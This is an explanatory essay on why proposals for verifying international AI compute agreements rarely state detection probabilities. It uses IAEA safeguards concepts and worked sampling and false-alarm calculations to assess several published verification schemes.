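# Why proposals for verifying AI compute agreements seldom state detection probabilities

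## What a detection probability is, and what AI compute verification tries to catch

AI compute verification means checking whether states and companies keep their promises about how they use the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI models. Since 2023, researchers have been working out how one state could confirm that another is keeping to a limit on such use, because they expect that rivals will not hold back AI development on trust alone. The party that must show it has complied is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. A detection probability is the chance that a check raises an alarm when there has been a violation of a stated size. Nuclear inspectors have used the term for decades, especially those at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

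### Why chips

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Researchers count these steps in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's growth, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. No single processor could do that in a useful time. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which would have taken one chip more than 6,000 years.

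Developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, so a much bigger run needs more chips or better ones. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Google trained one of its networks on 800 processors in 2016, while Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for its model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. Because chips differ between generations, researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

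*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips are a better target for monitoring than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a cheat can easily hide them. Chips are bulky in the quantities that matter, and few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML builds the lithography machines on which the most advanced factories depend. An inspector tracking new chips from the point of manufacture would therefore have only a few factories to watch.

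This reasoning applies only to large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because verifying anything smaller would require intruding on ordinary computers and measuring more precisely. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale.

### Declared and undeclared compute

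Verification starts with the prover declaring which chips and data centers it has and what it does with them. The verifier then checks that the prover uses its declared chips as reported and that it has no large stock of undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) sets out nearly the same two goals, finding the chips and confirming that known ones are not running a large training job. The IAEA also distinguishes between declared and undeclared nuclear material, and Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework when developing their own.

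A prover can cheat with declared chips by lying about what a job was, by reporting a forbidden job truthfully and hoping that nobody notices, or by running an extra job on a declared cluster and leaving it out of the report. The extra job could take up only a small share of a developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, as You estimates, then repeating the GPT-4 run would occupy around 8,300 H100s for three months, or about half a percent of that fleet. The verifier would have to detect a discrepancy smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of how many chips there are.

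Undeclared chips are hard to detect because verifiers don't know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have an identified corporate owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, but that about a million would still be unaccounted for. That million is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden and isn't evidence that anyone is hiding them. Some chips do seem to be smuggled, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

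A verifier has to do both jobs well, because a rational cheat picks whichever route is least likely to get it caught. Baker and colleagues draw the consequence that a scheme's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part. If the checks on declared data centers would catch a forbidden training run 95% of the time and the search for hidden ones would find it 20% of the time, the honest figure for the scheme is about 20%. (This ignores the cheat who splits a violation between the two, with each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold lower to allow for that.)

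### The four numbers in a detection goal

A government can learn almost nothing from being told only that a scheme has a 90% detection probability. In a booklet explaining its inspections to the public, the IAEA (1983) listed four quantities that need values before anyone can plan an inspection or judge how well it went. In AI verification terms, they are the detection threshold (the smallest violation the system is meant to catch), the detection time (the longest acceptable delay between a violation and its discovery), the detection probability, and the false-alarm rate (the chance that a check raises an alarm when the inspected party has complied).

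The threshold matters because big violations are easier to catch than small ones, and a simple case shows by how much. Imagine a store of 1,000 containers, each holding half a kilogram of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty 16 of them. An inspector measures containers picked at random, and misses the theft only if all 16 escape the draw. The formula in the *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) gives the number to pick as

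n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of containers, D is the number that the thief must empty, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the inspector is willing to accept. For a 90% detection probability β is 0.1, and the inspector must measure 135 containers. A 50% probability takes 43, and a 20% probability takes only 14.

If the state instead takes 4 kg, it empties eight containers, and the same 135 measurements detect the theft about 69% of the time. If it empties just one, they detect the theft 13.5% of the time. The inspector does the same work in each case, but the detection probability is 90%, 69% or 13.5%, depending on how much the state takes.

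The formula also assumes that the instrument always identifies an emptied container. The IAEA therefore splits detection probability into the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of identifying it as defective once selected. If the instrument in the example identified only four in five emptied containers, the 90% would fall to about 84%.

The speed of detection matters for a similar reason. A state that already has plutonium metal could shape it into bomb components in seven to ten days, so a 90% chance of noticing the loss at next year's inspection would be of little use. Similarly, GPT-4's training reportedly took about three months, so a verifier who came once a year could easily arrive after a model was finished.

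A detection probability is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, which is how often the verifier would accuse compliant parties. Any verifier can reach a 100% detection probability by accusing everyone at every visit.

The IAEA has public values for most of this. The table gives those in the 2022 glossary that bear on plutonium.

| Part of the goal | IAEA value for plutonium |
|---|---|
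| Detection threshold | 8 kg, one "significant quantity" |
| Detection time | No single figure; conversion times are 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds, 1–3 months for plutonium in irradiated fuel |
| Detection probability | 90% (high), 50% (medium) or 20% (low) |
| False-alarm rate | Generally small, with 1% as the example |

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which, according to the IAEA, the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the minimum needed for a chain reaction. The conversion times are estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each form of plutonium into the metal parts of a weapon, and the IAEA uses them to schedule inspections. The three detection probabilities are levels that inspectors choose when they decide how many items to sample, for uranium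 as well as plutonium. The probability they achieve can be lower if their instruments miss things. These are all planning values, and some are rough, but they show what the agency is aiming for.

### Why a more sensitive alarm cuts both ways

Counting containers is easier than accounting for plutonium in a plant that handles it as powder or liquid. Every measurement there has some error, so the books never balance exactly. The inspector has to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. The IAEA describes the usual choices as two or three standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures the typical size of the error.

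If a theft equals three standard deviations of the measurement error, and the errors follow a bell curve, an inspector who sets the alarm at three standard deviations will catch the theft half the time and wrongly suspect an honest plant 0.27% of the time. Lowering the alarm to two standard deviations raises the chance of catching the theft to 84%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to about 4.6%. Better measurement can improve both rates at once, which moving the alarm cannot do. If the inspector could halve the error, the same theft would equal six standard deviations, and an alarm set at three would catch it 99.9% of the time with false alarms still at 0.27%.

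A verifier who used power meters to estimate how hard a data center had been working would face the same choice. Baker and colleagues note that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations with the same meters has to accept more false accusations. A proposal that gives only a detection probability doesn't state how many false accusations to expect.

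Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false, because violations are presumably rare. Suppose a verifier carries out 1,000 inspections, one of which concerns a real violation, and each inspection has a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the real violation produces 0.9 alarms and the 999 compliant cases produce about 50. A government that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would therefore be wrong more than 98% of the time.

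Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% helps, but would still leave about 11 false alarms for every true one. The result also depends heavily on how common cheating is. If 100 of the 1,000 inspections concerned real violations, then at the original rates two alarms in three would be true. Nobody knows how common cheating would be under an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists.

The inspections are still useful. When a check with the original rates raises no alarm, the chance that there is a violation falls from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 9,500. An alarm can also lead to further inquiry. If the verifier ran a second check on every flagged case, with the same error rates but independent errors, the 50 false alarms would shrink to between two and three, and about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be true. However, the chance of catching the violation would fall from 90% to 81%,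 because both checks would have to flag it. The IAEA made a related point in 1983 about its aim of fewer than 5% false alarms. It used that number only to set sample sizes, and expected the real rate to be far lower because inspectors would follow up each anomaly and exclude the innocent cases. Baker and colleagues describe a similar process for AI, in which the verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates, and only later demands that a cluster pause. Each step takes time, though, and the follow-up also has to fit inside the detection time.

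### The missing numbers

A government deciding whether to sign an AI compute agreement would want to know how large a violation the checks would catch, how soon, how reliably, and how often they would flag a state that had done nothing wrong. Most proposals describe what the checks must catch, but few seem to give the probability of catching it, and false-alarm rates are even harder to find. Exceptions include Yonadav Shavit's founding 2023 proposal, which gives a detection probability, and some 2026 experiments that report error rates.

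The gap has three plausible explanations. Researchers may not be able to give the numbers yet, because many of the verification devices and methods are unbuilt or untested. They may be leaving the numbers to negotiators on purpose, because how much risk of undetected cheating a state can accept is a political question. Or there may be no agreed threat model, which would specify who might cheat, with what resources, for what purpose and on what scale. Without one, the violation isn't defined well enough to assign a probability to detecting it.

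## What the proposals of 2023 to 2026 state and leave out

All three explanations assume that the proposals omit detection probabilities. A reader can test this by noting what each proposal's checks must detect and which parts of a detection goal it states.

The comparison below covers three early proposals, from 2023 and 2024. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the founding scheme for monitoring chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, surveyed ten ways of detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, is a much longer catalogue, dated November 2024 on its title page. All three deal with agreements between states and try to cover both declared and undeclared compute, so they are easier to compare than papers about a single device.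 The comparison leaves out the proposals of 2025 and 2026, including Baker and colleagues' six layers of checks, so it cannot show how common the omission is across the field.

In the table, words in quotation marks are phrases that the authors used where a number could have gone.

| Proposal | What the checks must catch | Detection threshold | Detection time | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
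|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Large training runs that break agreed rules | Left open; examples from 3×10^23 to 1.3×10^28 FLOP | 30 days after the run ends | 90% | A symbol, with no value |
| Wasil and colleagues | Unauthorized training runs and data centers | Left to the agreement | "relatively quickly" | "very likely" | None in the main text |
| Scher and Thiergart | Unlocated chips, and large training runs on known chips | Left open; 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents | None in the chapters on compute | None in the chapters on compute | None in the chapters on compute |

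The only percentage in the table, 90%, is a target that Shavit used as an input to a calculation. He didn't claim to have measured how well his scheme would work.

### How the founding scheme would catch a training run

Shavit assumes the prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. His proposal for catching such a party combines records on the chip, records at the data center and a register of who owns which chips.

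Each chip's firmware (its low-level software) would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the neural network weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from its memory. Each copy is evidence of what the chip was training at that moment. The timing has to be random because a cheat could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The prover would keep the copy, and the verifier would get only a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data could produce.

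The prover would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the prover would have to supply a transcript of the training run that produced it. The two sides would then rerun parts of that training on a cluster they both trusted, to check whether it would have produced the fingerprinted weights. If so, the verifier could check whether the run followed the rules.

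A large training run leaves evidence on many chips. Finding it on one chip is enough to detect the run, so the verifier needs to inspect only a sample.

### The sampling formula

The number of chips that the verifier must inspect in each monitoring period, s, is given by

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × M/T, where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)).

Here q is the chance that a single inspection turns up evidence, and it has two parts. The first is the chance of picking a chip that took part in the forbidden run. H is the size of the run in FLOP and a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day, so a prover that trains for T days needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C, the number of chips the prover owns, gives the minimum share of its chips that took part.

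The second part is the chance that the chip took a snapshot during the run. Chips take an average of f snapshots a day, at random times, over a monitoring period of M days. The chance that a chip takes none is e^(−fM), so the chance that it takes at least one is 1 − e^(−fM).

A single inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − q, and s independent inspections all find nothing with probability (1 − q)^s. The verifier wants the second probability to be at most 1 − p, where p is its chosen detection probability. Solving for s gives the ratio of logarithms. The last factor, M/T, matters when the run lasts longer than one monitoring period, because the verifier then has several chances to detect the run and can inspect fewer chips each time.

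The Chinchilla in Shavit's title is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with 5.76×10^23 FLOP. Suppose that a company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses that much compute for forbidden training over 30 days, and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of the end of training. On Shavit's figures, an H100 can do 8.64×10^19 FLOP a day, so the training takes about 6,670 chip-days, or 222 chips for 30 days. He assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding at least one.

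A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.21% chance of yielding evidence against its owner. The verifier has to inspect roughly 1,090 chips a month, or 13,250 a year (rounded to 13,300 in his table).

This is nearly the same problem as finding emptied plutonium containers. If 211 (95% of 222) of 100,000 containers were empty, the IAEA's formula would require 1,085 measurements. This differs slightly from Shavit's result because the chip inspector in Shavit's model might pick the same chip twice.

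The verifier's workload depends heavily on p. With everything else equal, a 50% detection probability takes about 4,000 inspections a year and a 99% probability takes about 26,500. Each tenfold cut in the chance of missing the run adds about 13,300 inspections, so 99.9% would take nearly 40,000. Shavit expects an inspector to check 1,000 chips a year, so these workloads would need about four, 27 and 40 inspectors. A government can't weigh the risk of missing the run against the intrusion of more inspections if a proposal specifies only "high confidence".

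### Can the cheat beat the sampling?

Using fewer chips for longer would do little to help a company avoid detection. If it spread the Chinchilla job over 360 days, it would need only about 19 chips, and each random inspection would be much less likely to include one of them. But the verifier would get 12 monthly rounds of inspection instead of one, so the overall detection probability would still be about 90%. Shavit tested runs up to 100 times longer than the original and found that the detection probability fell by less than 5%.

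The company could instead do the opposite and use many chips so briefly that most never take a snapshot. With 2,222 chips, it could finish in three days, and each chip would have only a 26% chance of holding a fingerprint. But inspectors would have ten times as many chips to find, and the same 1,090 inspections would catch the run 99.8% of the time. Shavit proves that spreading a run over more chips never helps the cheat.

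Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, which is a particular worry if their government is organising the violation. An auditor checking any one company would then be looking for a much smaller share of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all provers as one large prover and sampling from the world's whole stock of chips.

The cost of inspections depends mainly on the size of the run they are meant to catch. He estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, which would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. He assumed a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If the stock were 20.2 million chips, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten start from, the same calculation would give about 470 inspectors.

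Nine or ten inspectors would be enough for runs of 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, but a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would require more than 4,000. The workload thus depends far more on the threshold than on whether the detection probability is 90% or 99%.

### What the 90% leaves out

The formula covers only runs that go well past the legal limit. A snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, and a run that barely crosses the limit leaves almost no incriminating snapshots. Shavit therefore gives his guarantee for runs of at least twice the limit. In the Chinchilla case, the 222 chips do 5.76×10^23 FLOP beyond the limit, after an equal amount of legal training.

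A verifier could restore the intended threshold by halving H, which would roughly double the inspections. Shavit suggests that smaller overruns may not matter much, since models improve only slowly as developers add compute.

The 90% also applies only to chips on the register. If the company had another 222 chips that nobody had registered, it could do the whole job on them, and no number of inspections of its registered chips would reveal it. Shavit wants governments to count chips as they leave the factory and follow each one to its owner. But he acknowledges that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them.

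Some registered chips would go unmonitored too. Data-center chips also do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish this from AI training. Until someone finds one, he accepts that some chips will have to run without the recording firmware. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor, which is a serious concession when the prover is a state that may be cheating.

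The formula also assumes that finding a chip used in a violation always proves the violation, which holds only if a cheat can never hide physical tampering or fake a transcript. Shavit has some reason for optimism about tampering, because most hardware attacks leave damage that would be very hard to conceal. He is much less sure about transcripts. Researchers had already devised ways to prove that someone trained a particular model, but others had found ways to fool the original method. Shavit's problem is harder, because the cheat knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the fake than on the original run. He leaves a secure method to future work.

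How much this matters depends on whether the failures are independent. If an inspector recognised only a random half of the chips used for cheating, the 90% in the example would fall to about 68%, and more inspections could make up the difference. But a cheat who has found a good way of faking transcripts can presumably use it on every chip. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a method exists and always works. The detection probability is then 63%. Doubling the inspections to 26,500 a year raises it only to 69%, and no number of inspections would raise it above 70%.

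The verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to its transcripts before it knows how they will be tested. The verifier could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. This might deter a covert adversary even if nobody could prove that the tests were sound, but such deterrence is hard to express as a percentage.

### Where the false alarms would come from

The sampling formula has no term for false alarms because, in the model, a compliant chip never shows signs of a violation. In real checks, repeating the same training steps on similar hardware gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept a transcript if the rerun comes close enough. A strict tolerance would reject some genuine transcripts, and a loose one would make it easier to pass off a fake.

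Shavit recognises the problem. His definition of a good transcript check requires it to accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, "for some small δ₁". δ₁ is therefore an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of a single check, but he doesn't give it a value.

The check would have to reject very few honest transcripts. If each of the 13,250 yearly inspections tested one transcript, and the check wrongly rejected one honest transcript in 1,000, a fully compliant company would face about 13 false accusations a year. To keep the chance of any false accusation in a year below 5%, the check could wrongly reject only about four honest transcripts in a million. Raising the detection probability to 99% would double the number of inspections, and so double the expected number of false accusations.

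Any follow-up to clear the innocent cases would also have to fit inside the scheme's 30 days.

The appendix also mixes up these probabilities. It concludes that a verifier who finds nothing wrong can be certain of compliance with a probability of at least 1 − p − δ₂, where δ₂ concerns fake transcripts. Elsewhere in the paper, p is the detection probability of 0.9, which would make the guaranteed certainty less than 10%, so Shavit presumably meant p here to be the chance of missing a violation. Even then, the expression ignores how common cheating is, which affects the chance that a party with a clean inspection is honest.

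### What "early and reliable" commits a verifier to

Wasil and colleagues say that verification should ideally give "early and reliable warning signs". By "early" they mean that the verifier would notice a violation before the violator had gained any meaningful advantage, and by "reliable" that the verifier would be very likely to detect it. These aims are sensible but too vague for planning inspections. Reading "very likely" as 99% instead of 90% would double the number of inspections needed in the Chinchilla example. The deadline is equally vague, because a meaningful advantage might take a few weeks or a few years to build up.

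Their ten methods fall into three groups. A state could use five of them without the suspect's consent:

- satellite and other remote sensing
- whistleblowers
- energy monitoring
- customs data
- financial intelligence

Another three methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on hardware that would track a chip's location or report forbidden uses. The paper describes a way to evade each method but doesn't estimate how often the evasion would succeed.

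The proposals do include figures in their accounts of precedents. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. This figure measures effort but doesn't show how likely those inspections were to find a violation.

The proposals state that no single method is foolproof, but that several together should work like slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. This claim is difficult to assess without detection probabilities. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together catch 87.5% of violations. If the same precautions defeated all three, they would together still catch only 50%.

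Their own examples suggest that the verification methods would often fail together. A cheat could put a data center underground to hide it from satellites, build it at a power plant to mask its energy use, and keep the staff small to reduce the risk of whistleblowers. Their tables list these as separate techniques, but one well-funded secret project could easily adopt all three.

Adding methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the ten methods independently had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state in a given year, the state would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The verifier could require two or three methods to agree before accusing a state, but it would then catch fewer real violations. Wasil and colleagues don't discuss how a verifier should combine conflicting signals, a question that the Swiss cheese picture makes easy to overlook.

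They also leave the detection threshold to whoever writes the agreement. They note that energy measurements may reveal only large violations and that researchers still need better ways to convert energy use into FLOP. For future work they suggest brainstorming sessions in which one side thinks of ways to hide a training run or data center and the other tries to catch it. If the two sides instead ran these exercises many times with real equipment, they could start to measure detection probabilities.

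### Numbers that measure something else

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each mechanism and estimate how many years it would take to develop. They also say that verification and enforcement should aim to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. That goal could be met even if nobody detected the cheating.

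They work out what this might involve for one mechanism, a cap on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Groups that train a model together must keep sharing large updates to its weights, while a group that only answers users' questions sends and receives short pieces of text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, they calculate that ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for every group, whereas the text needs about 85 kilobytes a second. They then allow for techniques that could cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. A cap of 125 kilobytes a second would leave enough room for the text and still slow training that uses these techniques about 100-fold.

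Scher and Thiergart present the cap as an illustration, and it would need revising as training methods changed. Even if the figure were right, it would apply only to a cheat who left the cap in place. A more determined one might smuggle in a separate communication device. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, inspections and enclosures that block radio signals, but they don't estimate how likely these are to stop or reveal the device, which a government would also want to know.

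They ask whether a verifier should watch data centers above a threshold of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that no one can give a firm answer yet. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. At the rate of progress they cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Another reason is that a cheat could divide 100,000 chips among 20 data centers, and a verifier who watched only the largest sites would miss all of them.

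Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, which involves an unstated choice about false alarms. A developer would show what its chips had been doing, and the verifier would check that too little time was left over for a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer reports a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5×10^25. Treating the difference as suspicious would lead the verifier to accuse honest developers, while ignoring it would leave room for a secret run half the size of the reported one. Scher and Thiergart recognise that cheats might exploit this gap and cite Baker and colleagues for progress on it, but they don't say how big a discrepancy should trigger an alarm.

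They come closer to discussing detection probability in an appendix on filters that would read the questions put to an AI model and its answers. They argue that such a filter could miss a large share of forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would involve many queries and catching one would be enough. This holds if the misses are independent. A filter that caught one forbidden query in 100 would then have a 99% chance of catching at least one out of 500. But if the cheat learned to phrase its questions so that the filter never noticed them, sending more of them would not make detection more likely.

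Large query volumes also mean more false alarms about honest users. A filter that wrongly flagged one innocent query in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion queries. Scher and Thiergart want people to check the flagged queries and worry about how to do this without leaking secrets, but they don't give the false-alarm rate, which the size of that problem depends on.

### How many proposals give each number

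Shavit's is the only one of the three proposals that states a detection probability. Its 90% is a planning target for one part of the scheme, and it assumes a complete register and reliable transcript checks. Shavit's is also the only proposal that gives a figure for detection time, 30 days.

None of the three proposals sets a detection threshold. Shavit calculates the workload for several sizes of training run, Wasil and colleagues leave the limit to the agreement, and Scher and Thiergart name three candidates without choosing one.

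No values for false-alarm rates appear in Shavit's paper, Wasil and colleagues' main text, or Scher and Thiergart's chapters on compute, though Shavit has a symbol for the rate.

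## The view that the measurements do not yet exist

Perhaps the proposals omit detection probabilities because nobody can measure them yet. An error rate describes how equipment performs, and much of the equipment in these proposals doesn't exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the vast majority of its verification approaches as needing years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues, who explain in most detail how the checks would fit together, write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

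Building the equipment wouldn't be enough to determine a detection probability, because the probability also depends on who is trying to evade the check. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails by chance. Two studies that Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. But a state hiding a training run would look for the design's weakest point, so its chance of success can't be inferred from the rate of errors caused by things like cosmic rays.

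Security hardware has often failed when people searched it for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Someone who tested the module a year earlier might have truthfully reported that it resisted every attack, but that report would have been useless as a forecast. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. An author can honestly report that a device has survived certain attacks, but this doesn't establish the probability that it will survive the next one.

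### Six layers and four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals, one for each way of cheating. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the prover's chips really did the work that the prover declared
- the declared work followed the rules
- the declared data centers did no other large job
- nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips

A verification layer is a set of similar checks that covers all four subgoals, so a complete layer could establish compliance without the others. The proposal includes six layers.

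| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips sign records of what they ran | Security hardware that can withstand a state, built into leading AI chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | A way to show that the chips ran only the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show that chips did more than the prover declared | Reliable estimates of the time and power a job needs, and tests for faked records |
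| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Evidence of how many would speak up |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away under questioning | Evidence of how well they could lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Evidence of how well a determined state could hide a project |

Any detection probability given for the network tap would be a guess, because the analysis software has not been written and nobody has collected the data it would run on. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the verifier would have to keep a sample or analyse the data as it arrived. The verifier would then have to work out from the data whether the chips had run anything undeclared, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

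Analog sensors are simpler devices, but the verifier still has to interpret what they record. An AI chip can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. The verifier could assume that the prover did its declared work efficiently and treat any extra chip time as unexplained.

If the verifier assumes that chips run at 50% of their theoretical speed and an honest developer manages only 40%, the developer will be unable to account for a fifth of its chips' running time. If the verifier assumes 40% and a cheat secretly reaches 50%, the cheat will have a fifth of its chip time free for a forbidden job. The assumption therefore affects both the detection probability and the false-alarm rate, and nobody can calculate either without knowing how much efficiency varies. Baker and colleagues recognise the risk to honest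 developers and suggest helping them reach the assumed speed, perhaps with compensation, but they don't estimate how many would fall short.

The argument from unbuilt equipment is weaker for the other three layers. Whistleblower programs, interviews and spying already exist, but there is no good estimate of how people would behave, and small differences in their behavior could greatly change the chance of detection. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If a forbidden project had that many staff, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 25%. A government could also tell only 30 people what the project was for, which would lower the chance of a report to 26% even if each had a 1% chance of reporting it.

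Detection probabilities are hard to estimate from past cases. The records of a whistleblower program, for example, include the violations that people reported but not those that everyone kept quiet about.

### What the assessments produced

Baker and colleagues say in their method section that they assessed each mechanism's chance of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, and how often it would raise false alarms. Their appendices on method and on how to build the mechanisms give neither rate for any mechanism. Two footnotes mention 90%, but only as an example of how confident a verifier might be that a party had complied, which is different from a detection probability, as the earlier example of 1,000 inspections showed.

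The team assessed the mechanisms by judgement. They used published research and 18 expert interviews to consider how a prover might evade each mechanism and what innocent activity might trigger it. The main mechanisms are those for which they could outline a plausible defence against every method of evasion they had identified. They classed 15 others as supplementary because these covered too little or because a prover could clearly evade them.

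This sorting helps people decide what to build, but it can't be turned into percentages. A defence against every known trick might stop nearly all cheats or very few, depending on how many tricks remain undiscovered.

Baker and colleagues want researchers to build prototypes and run pilot programs, and then have world-class teams attack the resulting designs before mass production. Those attacks could produce the first meaningful error rates. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. One exception was research on FlexHEGs, secure devices that would sit beside AI chips and check what they do. Funders granted $4.1 million for this research in 2024. With so little work under way, it isn't surprising that their report contains no measured error rates.

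### Why the whole is harder than the parts

Even if researchers measured every layer separately, they couldn't simply combine the results. Suppose that each of the six layers catches half of all violations and wrongly flags a compliant party 5% of the time. The table shows how the whole system would perform under different assumptions.

| How the layers behave | What counts as an alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
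|---|---|---|---|
| All six are independent | Any one layer | 98% | 26% |
| All six are independent | At least two layers | 89% | 3% |
| Two groups of three; each group succeeds or fails as one | Any one layer | 75% | 10% |
| All six succeed or fail as one | Any one layer | 50% | 5% |

In the first row, the probability that all six layers miss a violation is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, and the probability that none of them falsely flags a compliant party is 0.95^6, or about 74%.

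Testing one layer at a time cannot show which row is right. Testers would have to try the same violations against several layers and record how often every layer missed the same violation.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but they also describe weaknesses that several layers share. The technical layers all rely on secure software and hardware, and both off-chip layers might send their data to the same kind of trusted computer cluster for analysis. A small, loyal and closely watched team would make whistleblowers, revealing interviews and informants all less likely. The row with two groups of three roughly represents these shared weaknesses, and its detection probability is 75% instead of 98%.

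The layers could also make each other more effective. A state that wanted to break the security on its chips would need hardware experts, and one of them might report the effort. Whistleblower programs would then be most useful when the chips' security had failed. If this happened often enough, the real figure could exceed 98%, so both the direction and the size of the error are uncertain.

Extra layers help only with the subgoals they cover, and a rational cheat will exploit the weakest subgoal. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become impractical as violations require less computing power. If they are right, even excellent measurements of chips, taps and sensors at declared sites wouldn't give a government the figure it most needs.

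False alarms accumulate across subgoals because a compliant party has to pass the checks for all four, whereas a cheat needs to get past only one. If each layer ran an independent check for each subgoal, there would be 24 checks. With a 5% false alarm rate for each check, a compliant party would face at least one false alarm 71% of the time. Adding a subgoal raises this probability, even though it does not help catch a cheat who uses a different route.

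### Estimates, targets and false authority

One objection is that engineers don't wait for complete measurements. They estimate how likely a reactor or a spacecraft is to fail before anyone has operated it, using tests of its parts and a good deal of judgement, and publish the result with error bars. Researchers could estimate detection probabilities the same way.

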